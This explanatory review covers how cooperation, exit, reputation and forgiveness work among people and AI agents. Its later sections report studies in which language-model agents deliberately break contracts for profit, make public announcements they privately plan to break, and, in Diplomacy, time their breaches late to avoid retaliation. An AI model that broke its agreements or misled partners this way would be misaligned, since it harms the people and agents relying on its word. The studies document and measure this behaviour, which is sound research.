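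According to Fleischmann and colleagues, Leung and Turrini (2024) found that most agents learned to use Out-for-Tat when they could choose when to leave. An earlier study, *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), trained selfish agents by trial and error. Agents that could choose their partners learned to play tit-for-tat and kept cooperating, while those that met partners at random learned to always defect.

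### What people do when they can walk away

Exit may work less well among people, who sometimes leave relationships that are worth keeping. In Wilson and Wu's experiment, pairs worked on a joint project, and the fixed payment for leaving can represent what a person would expect to earn with a new partner. Participants began by cooperating in 63 percent of relationships when they could leave and in 49 percent when they could not.

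After making an effort and seeing the project fail, experienced participants chose to leave 27 percent of the time if leaving paid more than $1.00 per round, and 4 percent of the time if it paid less.

Wilson and Wu then gave the two partners different payments when a relationship ended:

| Who received the larger payment | Payments per round | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The partner who ended the relationship | $1.25 and $0.75 | Most people left at the first opportunity |
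| The other partner | $1.35 and $1.25 | People left less often, but were less likely to return to cooperation once they had started to defect |
| The partner whom a judge found more cooperative | $1.25 and $0.75 | Earnings were the highest in the study |

When the first partner to leave received a reward, both partners often gave up a relationship that would have paid more even if neither had made any effort. The judge's rule used the same two amounts but had the opposite effect. A player who suspected a partner of cheating could leave without losing too much, while a cheat had reason to fear the relationship ending. Participants cooperated at very high rates and tolerated more failures, so they ended fewer relationships than when both partners received $1.25. A court or platform that can establish fault could therefore make the threat of leaving more effective, even though people would carry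 it out less often.

Other experiments also found that people can earn less when leaving is easy. *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships* compares pairs who had to stay together with pairs who could separate and find new partners, in a game about ordering stock before demand is known. Pairs who had to stay together earned more on average. In *Better stuck together or free to go?*, participants contributed to joint projects with uncertain results and could leave their partners. Those who faced higher barriers to leaving earned more overall. Many left as soon as they could, often because they feared that their partner would exploit them or leave first.

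### Agreements that allow exit

An agreement can treat leaving as a violation or as an acceptable way out. Song and Han compare the two in their one-shot game. Being able to leave made players more willing to accept a commitment but did not make them cooperate. Under the strict rule, an institution rewards players who commit and then cooperate. Under the flexible rule, it rewards every committed player who does not defect, including those who leave.

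The flexible rule has a loophole because a player can commit, leave before any cooperation takes place, and still collect the reward. The reward is the same whether players cooperate or leave, so it gives them no reason to prefer cooperating. Under the strict rule, a player who leaves forfeits the reward.

In the simulations, a reward of about 0.75 was enough under the strict rule to move a population from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating when the payoff was 0.1 for leaving and 1 for mutual cooperation. As the payoff for leaving rose, players who committed and then defected became rarer, and conditional cooperators remained common. Under the flexible rule, a higher payoff for leaving increased the number of players who committed and left, and reduced the number of conditional cooperators.

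More cooperation did not always bring higher payoffs. When leaving had a high payoff and the reward was 0.5 or less, the flexible rule often produced higher total welfare than the strict rule because players could take a good alternative. The strict rule regained its advantage when arranging commitments greatly reduced payoffs. Under either rule, a very large reduction could leave a cooperative population with a net loss. Agreements should therefore reward completion when only the current partners can do the task, but may do better to permit exit when the partners have valuable alternatives.

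### Reputation

Violators can't escape the consequences by leaving if later partners know about the violation. The public-commitment model in *Words are not Wind* relies on this effect of reputation, without compensation. Players using its most successful strategy commit only to partners they consider good, cooperate if both sides commit, and defect otherwise. Everyone observes the result and forms a good opinion of players who cooperate under a commitment and a bad opinion of those who defect under one. Observers ignore behavior outside commitments.

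That last rule solves an old problem with reputation. If observers condemned every defection, a player who refused to help a known cheat would look like a cheat too. In this model, the player can decline to commit and then defect without losing anyone's trust, and observers don't need to agree on whether the other player deserved it.

Observers hold private opinions of each player, and these are sometimes wrong. If observers misread one action in a hundred, on average 99 percent of them trust a player who keeps commitments and 1 percent trust one who breaks them. A repeat violator can still look for new partners but will rarely find one willing to commit.

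A player can repair a bad reputation by keeping a later commitment, because an observer who sees this forms a good opinion of the player again. But someone must first agree to commit with that player. A player whom nobody trusts can therefore recover only if the population includes players who commit with anyone.

In the model, players never defect by accident, so this mostly affects cheats. If accidents did happen, honest players would face the same danger, and more accurate observers would increase it. With 50 observers who each misread 5 percent of actions, there is about an 8 percent chance that all of them see a defection correctly and the player loses everyone's trust. If they misread only 1 percent, the chance is about 61 percent. With a reliable public record, one accident can therefore end a player's chance of cooperating with any future partner.

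Players who commit to anyone prevent this, and in the simulations they often coexist with more selective players, but cheats can exploit them. When the benefit of cooperation was very high compared with the cost of a commitment, players who commit to anyone became more common, then cheats did too, and overall cooperation fell slightly.

### Language models whose partners change

*CoopEval*, published in April 2026, tests whether AI agents based on language models can use reputation in this way. It covers six models, all now several releases old, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four games, among them the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

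In the repeated versions, another round followed with probability 0.8, and the agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds. They either kept the same partners or changed them every round. With changing partners, they saw a new partner's past actions, and in one version also how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The following scores put universal defection at 0 percent and full cooperation at 100 percent:

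| Setting | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round, no mechanism | 7% |
| Same partners | 59% |
| Changing partners, with their past actions | 32% |
| Changing partners, with their earlier partners' actions too | 23% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% |

In theory, strategies like grim trigger can sustain full cooperation in all of these settings except the first. The low scores when partners change therefore reflect how the agents played. The agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good record did little to encourage cooperation from others.

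Harsh responses to defectors can spread when partners change. An agent that punishes a defector has a defection on its own record, and its next partner may punish it for that. These agents did slightly worse when they had information about earlier partners, even though it should help them recognise justified punishment. They mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 percent of their explanations, far more than in the other settings. Shorter histories also improved cooperation, which suggests that the agents had trouble using the information.

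The researchers contrast this with an experiment in which people gave more when they could repay kindness through a third person than when they could repay it directly. The researchers did not test the public-commitment model's rule that only actions within an agreement count. Under that rule, these agents would not need to judge why someone had punished a partner, so it might suit them better than a longer record.

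### Expelling and readmitting group members

A group can expel a violator without ending cooperation among everyone else. In a ten-member group expected to last 100 rounds, where each member errs 1 percent of the time, cooperation lasts only about 9.6 rounds on average if the first mistake ends it for everyone. If the group permanently expels only the member who erred, each member takes part in about 50 rounds on average. If it readmits expelled members after five rounds, each takes part in about 95.

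Five rounds of exclusion deter a member from defecting only if the gain from defecting is smaller than the value of the missed rounds. A member who can immediately join another group misses nothing, unless the new group makes newcomers wait or accept low payoffs at first.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, in *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, studied exclusion in repeated public goods games where expelling a member has a cost. Cooperators preferred to expel violators briefly or not at all, unless the cost was very low and violators paid no compensation. The length of the exclusion made no difference among defectors, because they contributed nothing whether they were in the group or not.

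*Forgiveness evolves to ensure cooperation in long-term agreements*, a companion summary by Martinez Vaquero, Han and colleagues, reports that readmitting expelled members is more efficient than bearing the cost of keeping them out. In these models, a group stays cooperative only if a member who defects immediately pays to repair the damage.

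## Do AI agents keep agreements, and what do they do when a partner does not?

Expelling violators and later readmitting them works only if most members keep their agreements most of the time. Whether AI agents keep agreements depends on the model, the game and their instructions. Researchers first studied this with agents built for a board game, and then with language models.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

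In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They need each other's support to make progress, so they negotiate before every turn, but the rules allow them to break their agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that DeepMind had trained to play without communicating and gave them a way to make agreements about the next turn. In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other. In the other, they could agree on the exact moves that both would make. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

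The researchers then introduced agents that could break their agreements. One type ignored its agreements when choosing moves. The other looked for its most profitable move, assuming its partner would comply. Both types won more often than agents that always complied, and the second won two to three times as often.

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences, both of which begin with a partner's first violation and last for the rest of the game:

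| Response to a violation | What the victim does | How violators of the second type fare |
|---|---|---|
| None | Continues to make agreements | They win two to three times as often as the others |
| Stop negotiating | Makes no further agreements with the violator | Their advantage shrinks greatly or disappears, but they can still win more often when few players respond this way |
| Sanction | Also chooses moves that reduce the violator's chance of winning | They win much less often than the others when most players sanction |

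An agent that stops negotiating with a violator ends their agreements, but the two still interact because both remain on the board. This is a weak punishment, since the violator can still make agreements with players it has not yet cheated. A sanctioning agent gives equal weight to raising its own chance of winning and lowering the violator's. This goes further than a termination rule, which only takes away the benefits of future cooperation.

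The researchers tuned a more careful violator to play against six sanctioning agents, to see whether it could get around the stronger defence. It complied until a violation would bring a large immediate gain and its partners could do little to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7 percent of its agreements and won only 1.0 to 1.7 percent more often than the sanctioning agents. In the version with agreements not to attack, it first broke one on turn 82 on average, in games of about 101 turns.

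It won about 53 percent of the games in which it broke an agreement. But it chose to break agreements when its partners were weak, so this figure does not show how much it gained from the violation itself.

The small remaining advantage is one reason a population of sanctioning agents is not fully stable. If the agents could keep learning, some might start to break agreements late in the game. Sanctioning agents also give up part of their own chance of winning to harm a violator. This matters little while violations are rare, but if they spread, agents may do better to stop sanctioning. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe the population as only close to an equilibrium. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggest that reputation, or repeated games against the same opponents, may be needed to keep cooperation from eroding.

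The study provides little evidence about how much is lost by punishing accidents, because agents that intended to comply always managed to do so. Two sanctioning agents therefore never punished each other by mistake.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

Language models can be unforgiving without being programmed to be. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, Akata and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 played repeated two-player games like the grim trigger strategy, defecting permanently after its partner defected once.

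Newer models have also responded harshly. The six models in *CoopEval* usually defected against a partner who had just defected, although this does not show how long they would have continued. More recent evidence comes from ContractSim, the simulated supply contract described earlier. Sajja and Zimmermann had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out 180 ready-made contracts in each role, with instructions to maximise their own earnings. Their partners were programs that followed one of three fixed policies:

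- always keep the contract, whatever the model does;
- keep the contract until the model violates it, then stop for good;
- never pay or deliver anything.

When the partner never performed, the models violated the contract in return in 89.5 to 100 percent of the relevant games. The rate was always 100 percent when the models were suppliers, but we can infer little about their choices from this. The program designed to keep every contract also had a 100 percent violation rate as a supplier, presumably because it ran out of money for ingredients when the customer did not pay.

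As customers, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld payment in every relevant game, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 89.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 was also the slowest to respond. As a customer, it still complied in 22 percent of the weeks after the supplier's first violation. As a supplier, it lost an average of $19.60 before it gave up, compared with $11.40 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol.

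These results cannot show whether the models would overlook a single mistake, because the partner never performed. The published figures do include five such cases among each model's 180 games as a customer against the second program. In those games, the supplier tried to keep the contract but failed before the customer had violated it, and none of the three models then made any of the remaining payments in full.

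This looks like the behaviour reported for GPT-4, but five games per model is a very small sample. Some of the failures may have come so late that only one payment remained. A customer that paid a reduced amount would also count as violating the contract, so the figures do not distinguish a modest deduction from stopping payment entirely.

### Who breaks the contract first?

The models also violated contracts when their partners had done nothing wrong. The table shows how often each model was the first to violate a contract with a partner that would have stopped for good in response. It also gives the share of these violations that Sajja and Zimmermann's analysis classified as deliberate:

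| Model | Violated first as customer | Deliberate | Violated first as supplier | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |

The classification is less certain for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, because 63 of its 162 violations had no usable reasoning. Most of Gemini 3.6 Flash's violations as a supplier were planning failures, in which it planned to comply but lacked ingredients or money, or didn't follow its own plan.

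The models violated contracts about as often when a careful supplier had a 95 percent chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55 percent chance, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain the results. Violations also remained common when the researchers presented the same task as hotel cleaning or hosting AI models.

Breaking contracts was usually profitable. An honest customer gained about $144 on average compared with having no contract, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained $166 as a customer. It complied in 83 percent of the weeks before any violation by its partner, as we would expect from a customer that makes five of six payments and withholds the last. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned about a tenth more than an honest program. Gemini 3.6 Flash earned less than the honest program, so its failures hurt both sides.

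The partner's policy of stopping after a violation made almost no difference to how often the models violated first. Customers did so in 54 percent of games on average against a partner that would stop, and in 50 percent against one that would not. Suppliers did so in 29 and 30 percent. Both partners were programs that behaved identically until the first violation, so the models had little opportunity to learn which one they faced. Even a customer that knew its partner would stop would lose nothing by withholding the final payment, because there would be no more deliveries to stop.

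The models violated the contract first in only 2.8 to 13.1 percent of games when the researchers added one of two instructions. In the first, the researchers told the models not to violate the contract unless their partner had, and to plan ahead so that nothing would force them to. In the second, they told the models that the game was repeated and that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they committed a violation. Advice to plan ahead under uncertainty, without either instruction, had no significant effect.

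The second instruction amounts to the threat behind a termination rule. The models responded to it even though they carried out only one contract, so a threat can influence them before they see it enforced. But complying reduced their earnings. With both instructions, customers' earnings fell towards those of an honest program, and suppliers earned substantially less than an honest program did. Gemini 3.6 Flash still earned more than an honest customer because it continued to break some contracts.

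### Broken announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, published in July 2026, Shi and colleagues studied a weaker kind of commitment, the public announcements described earlier. Groups of five agents run by the same model played ten rounds of one game, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each model and game. The table shows how often the agents' actions differed from their announcements:

| Game | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
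|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 27% | 97% | 98% |
| Visiting a bar that may be crowded | 37% | 49% | 99% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 54% | 74% | 10% |
| Volunteering to prevent a loss for everyone | 62% | 29% | 66% |
| Contributing to a common pool | 20% | 26% | 88% |
| Working on a project where the lowest effort counts | 0% | 15% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it had announced in the project game, where all the agents chose the highest effort and earned the most they could. Across all the games and models, agents broke about half of their announcements, and they had privately planned to break about four-fifths of those. The planned share was much lower in some games. GPT-5.2, for example, had planned only about a third of its departures from what it announced about visiting the bar.

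Agents sometimes help their partners by breaking an announcement. In the restaurant game, diners split the bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal that the others help pay for. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2's agents ordered the expensive meal and earned 2. Llama's agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal, then ordered the cheap one and earned almost 3. A rule that ended the game whenever an action differed from an announcement would have punished Llama's agents for cooperating.

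Agents can keep their word without cooperating. In the common-pool game, GPT-5.2 broke 97 percent of its announcements in the first round and 5 percent in the last, but its average payoff ended at 5.03, barely above the 5 that agents earn when nobody contributes. Its agents had mostly learned to announce that they would contribute little. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 100 percent of its announcements in the first round and 8 percent in the last, while its payoff rose from 5 to about 6.1. Agents earn 7.5 when everyone contributes fully. If the first broken announcement had ended the game, neither model would have reached the later rounds, when it broke fewer announcements.

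Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. When one Llama agent shared a restaurant bill with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to trust the others' announcements and order the cheap meal, while they ordered the expensive one. Learning their announcements before making its own did not help.

The gap lasted for all ten rounds, so the Llama agent did not protect itself by changing its response. But when two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned more than the GPT-5.2 agents.

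These announcements were not full agreements, because nobody had to accept them and breaking one carried no penalty. The high rates in the table may overstate how often the same models would break an agreement both sides accepted.

### Promises that someone else made

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, asked how models treat a promise when there is no later round for anyone to respond. They used the same six games, but each model played once and did not write its own promise. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in groups of three to five players, and covered every possible combination of announcements.

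The models broke 56.6 percent of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with group size.

Who would benefit made a large difference. The researchers calculated how often models broke a promise with a particular effect when the game allowed it:

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models took the opportunity |
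|---|---|
| Helps the model without harming the group | 73% |
| Helps the model at the group's expense | 38% |
| Helps the group but does not help the model | 28% |
| Helps neither | 19% |

The models were therefore much more likely to break a promise when doing so did not hurt the group. Some of the remaining violations were probably miscalculations. In the fishing game, for example, models sometimes destroyed a fish stock by overfishing when keeping their promise would have preserved it.

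In the one-shot study, most of the explanations that models gave for breaking a promise did not clearly acknowledge that they were breaking it. Agents in the July study usually planned their deviations, but that study asked them to state both what they would announce and what they would do, which draws attention to any difference. The one-shot study supplied the promise and asked only for brief reasoning, so a model that did not mention the promise may have ignored it or may have left it out of a short answer.

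In ContractSim's main tests and both studies of announcements, the researchers told the models to maximise their own payoff, so the results apply to agents pursuing that narrow goal. The effect of ContractSim's added instructions suggests that the same models could behave much better with a different goal.

### What frequent violations mean for a termination rule

The more often partners cheat on purpose, the stronger the case for a firm response. Agents that kept making agreements with violators did badly in Diplomacy, as did the Llama agent that kept trusting the Claude agents' announcements. A rule that ends a relationship at the first violation would limit such losses. But if violations are as common as in ContractSim, the rule would also end most relationships quickly.

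To estimate how quickly, suppose that two agents could expect to complete ten contracts in a row, that either agent's first violation ends the relationship, and that each agent violates independently at the rate measured against honest partners. The formula for the expected number of rounds, applied to whole contracts, gives the following:

| Customer and supplier | Contracts completed without a violation | Average number of contracts before the relationship ends |
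|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles | 7% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in both roles | 42% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash in both roles | 47% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 as customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash as supplier | 61% | 2.2 |
| Both violate 13.1% of contracts | 76% | 3.1 |
| Both violate 2.8% of contracts | 94% | 6.7 |

The averages include the contract in which the violation occurs. The last two rows use the highest and lowest rates that Sajja and Zimmermann found after instructing the models to comply or telling them about repeated dealings. Even at the lowest rate, the agents lose a third of the contracts they could have made. The first four rows probably exaggerate the problem, because agents that knew about the rule would have a reason to violate less often. That reason is weaker when partners are likely to violate anyway, because there is less future cooperation to protect, as with accidents.

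A partner that deliberately violates an agreement can still be worth dealing with. A customer that makes five payments out of six may be profitable for the supplier, depending on the size of the last payment. Instead of refusing all future business, the supplier could ask for that payment before the final delivery, an option it does not have with an agent that never pays anything.

The threat to stop cooperating is also weaker when violations come late. The tuned violator in Diplomacy waited until late in the game, and GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited until it had received all its goods. By then, the violator loses almost nothing if its partner ends the current agreement. To deter late violations, the threat has to cover later games or contracts, and the violator must expect to need the same partner again.

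Always stopping after the first violation would also treat very different suppliers alike. If all first violations divide between deliberate and unintentional in the same proportions as the classified ones, Claude Opus 5 deliberately broke about 37 percent of its contracts as a supplier and violated another 4 percent through planning failures or misread terms. Gemini 3.6 Flash deliberately broke about 4 percent and violated another 12 percent unintentionally. A customer following this rule would mostly be protecting itself from deliberate breaches by Claude Opus 5, but would usually be punishing Gemini 3.6 Flash for a mistake.

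## Does cooperation between AI agents recover after a breach?

Giving a supplier a second chance after an honest mistake is worthwhile only if the two sides can cooperate again. Researchers have begun to test this with AI agents, but most experiments cover only one part of the recovery, such as whether the wronged agent becomes less wary or how it responds to an apology.

### Paying to check a partner's work

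*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how often agents chose to pay to check a teammate's work. In the experiment, four agents need a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent receives one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. Each agent can see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or submit a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, but a wrong one eliminates the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

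Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a program whose answers Chen controlled. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The table shows the average number of checks per game:

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong only in the first game |
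|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent. The two smaller models cut back much less.

The last column covers the ten games after the partner's single failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as often as if it had no memory of the partner's later good record. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 checked somewhat less because of that record, but still more than with a partner that had never failed. Chen describes this as the general pattern, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked equally often whether or not the partner had failed.

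Trust also recovered more slowly than it formed. When a partner was right from the start, models checked it much less within a few games. After an early failure, they reduced their checking gradually, and most were still checking more at the eleventh game than they did with a partner that had been right from the start.

When the partner was right for three games and then wrong for two, the models went back to checking more often. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks per game on this schedule, compared with 1.3 when the partner never failed.

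### When failures come close together

Models also differed in which partners they checked. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at the partner that had failed, up from 7 percent without memory. The two Claude models aimed only about a quarter of theirs at that partner, as they had before, so one agent's failure led them to check teammates that had done nothing wrong more often.

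But when the partner failed twice in a row, in games 1 and 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 percent of its checks at that partner, compared with 24 percent when the failures came in games 1 and 5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 53 and 37 percent. The total number of checks was almost the same on both schedules, so consecutive failures made these models shift checks toward that partner rather than check more.

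A third of the games used to calculate the lower figures were played before the second failure. This probably explains part of the difference for Opus, but not for Sonnet.

Chen argues that an agent that only counted failures would treat the two schedules alike, or react more strongly to the more recent failure. But if a partner's errors tend to cluster, two in a row are a better sign of a continuing fault than two far apart, so the stronger reaction may be reasonable.

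An established good record protected the partner with some models but not others. In the last three games, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 39 percent of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 55 percent when the failures came in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share of their checks at the partner after the later failures. Each of these figures comes from only ten runs.

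The partner failed by giving wrong answers rather than by breaking promises. It gained nothing from failing and never apologised. The other agents could infer its errors only from conflicting endorsements or a failed password. The results are therefore most relevant to accidental violations, where the victim needs to know how reliable a partner is. They do not show whether the same models would forgive a partner that had cheated them for profit.

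A victim can check the other party's conduct instead of ending the relationship, just as a customer could inspect the next few deliveries after a short one. But too much checking also does harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score on every schedule, and 99 percent of its eliminations happened because nobody submitted a password. Hesitation carries a heavy penalty in this game, so caution may do less harm elsewhere.

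### Apologies that cost nothing

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied violations that benefited the violator. They told two agents run by the same model how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

Four models produced 8,640 such records, but each is a separate case rather than part of a continuing relationship. Although the instructions described the game as repeated, the agents had not played the earlier round, and the game ended after their next choice.

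In most records, an apology was only a message. The following table shows how often agents cooperated after one of them had defected against a cooperative partner and then apologised:

| Model | Violator cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always cooperated after apologising, but many victims defected anyway. When Claude Opus 4.8 did not apologise for a violation, it cooperated only 41 percent of the time afterwards, and the victim 46 percent. Whether Claude apologised therefore helped predict what would happen next. The other models apologised after almost every violation of this kind, so their apologies were of little use for prediction.

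After both agents had defected, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned to mutual cooperation almost every time. Recovery was much harder when only one agent had defected.

### Apologies with compensation

In 480 of the 8,640 records, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points. In one version of the game, agents received 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection. A lone defector received none, and its victim received 10. The researchers tested each model 30 times after a one-sided defection:

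| Model | Violators that paid | Average payment | Mutual cooperation after payment | Mutual cooperation after an apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one case |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No cases |

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro come closest to the theory of costly apology. Violators cooperated in the next round whether or not they had paid, but victims cooperated after every payment and after only 4 of 22 apologies without one. This does not prove that the payment persuaded the victims, because violators chose when to pay, and those that paid may also have written more convincing messages.

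With Mistral Large 3, compensation failed mainly because of the victims. Violators paid every time and then cooperated in 18 of 30 cases, but the victim cooperated only once. Unlike victims in the evolutionary models, these victims could accept the payment and then defect.

Some of Claude's failures may have come from confusion about the game, in which option A was defection and option B was cooperation. In one case, Claude spent 2 points and proposed that both agents choose option A from then on so that both would do better. Both agents then chose A, and each ended up worse off than if they had cooperated.

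### Were the payments large enough?

To deter cheating, a payment must exceed what the violator gained. That gain was 2 points in two versions of the game and 5 in the third, where mutual cooperation was less rewarding. If violators paid similar amounts in each version, the average payments of 3.5 to 5 points were enough in the first two but not in the third.

Proving good intentions requires a larger sacrifice. By Ohtsubo and Watanabe's reasoning, a cheat would sacrifice up to what it could gain by exploiting the victim again. If the victim forgives, the cheat can defect again and receive 0 penalty points in the next round, instead of the 6 or 8 from mutual defection. A sacrifice of 4 or 5 points could therefore still come from a cheat.

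Victims had reason to doubt that violators who paid would cooperate afterwards. Violators run by Claude Opus 4.8 defected again after 9 of 14 payments, and those run by Mistral Large 3 after 12 of 30. Those run by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro paid the most on average and always cooperated afterwards. This fits the idea that larger payments signal better intentions, but a comparison of four models is weak evidence.

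### Retaliation and a costly concession

In a longer game, an agent retaliated against a betrayal and then forgave it after a costly concession. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) had two agents run by Gemini Pro choose how much to produce in each of ten rounds. For each unit it produced, an agent earned 15 minus the two agents' combined output. If each agent maximises only its own earnings, both produce 5 and earn 25 each. If both restrict output to 3.75, each earns about 28.

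The agents had settled on 3.75 by round 5. The researchers then made one of them overproduce in round 6 and cut its output sharply in round 7. Because the agents moved at the same time, the other could respond to the betrayal only in round 7, which gives the following earnings:

| Round | Violator's output | Victim's output | Violator earns | Victim earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
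| 6: betrayal | 5.625 | 3.75 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| 7: concession and retaliation | 2.5 | 5 | 18.8 | 37.5 |

After the concession, the victim returned to 3.75. Over the two rounds, the violator earned about 6 less than it would have by cooperating, and the victim earned about 2 more. Like an apology with compensation, the concession transferred value to the victim without reducing the pair's total earnings, which were the same in round 7 as under cooperation.

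The experiment shows that cooperation can recover this way, but not how often agents would restore it on their own, because the researchers imposed both the betrayal and the concession. The agents may also have been following instructions, since a prompt for another game in the study told them to match cooperation and punish exploitation.

Cooperation weakened again near the end of the game, when the agents had little future cooperation left to lose. In games with more than two agents, cooperation failed if the agents could see only the total output. The firms in Green and Porter's model face a similar problem when they cannot tell from a low price who overproduced.

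When nobody arranges a concession, models may forgive much less often. In one tournament in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's model cooperated again immediately after a partner exploited it 15.5 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini did so 3.4 percent of the time. These rates rose to 23.4 and 11.0 percent in a tournament that always included a player that moved at random. People in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues also became more lenient when accidents were possible, at least while they were rare.

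Across the same two tournaments, the rate at which OpenAI's model cooperated after exploiting a partner rose from 33 to 45 percent, while Gemini's fell slightly, from 20 to 19 percent. Gemini still finished the noisier tournament with four surviving players to OpenAI's two, so making amends more often did not bring greater success.

### Does a longer memory make agents less forgiving?

An agent that remembers more can tell an isolated mistake from a pattern, but it also continues to see old violations. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from none to 80. They tested seven models with downloadable weights in four games of up to 500 rounds. The agents played copies of themselves and knew that after each round there was a 99 percent chance of another.

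With no history at all, cooperation was usually low. It rose sharply in most cases when agents could see one or two rounds, but a longer history then reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, at least 90 percent of choices were cooperative whenever agents could see two rounds or more. The same model could behave very differently from one game to another:

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
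|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, trust game | 98% | 90% | 98% |

Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma once they could see any history. Their games provide little evidence about forgiveness because there were almost no violations to forgive.

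Liu and colleagues then tested whether the harm came from the length of the history or from its contents. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 7 to 97 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 10 to 84 percent for Gemma 3 12B, but only from 35 to 45 percent for Mistral 7B. The old defections were a major cause of the low cooperation in some models. A real agreement cannot rely on a false record, though parties could agree to delete old violations after a period of good behaviour.

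Forgetting puts an agent at a disadvantage when its partner remembers. In the trust game, the researchers paired agents that saw two rounds of history with agents that saw 80. With Llama 4 Scout, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated 32 percent of the time and its partner 4 percent.

Written reasoning sometimes made the problem worse. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered immediately, but cooperated only 7 percent of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemma 3 12B in a public goods game, where cooperation was 53 percent with reasoning and zero without it.

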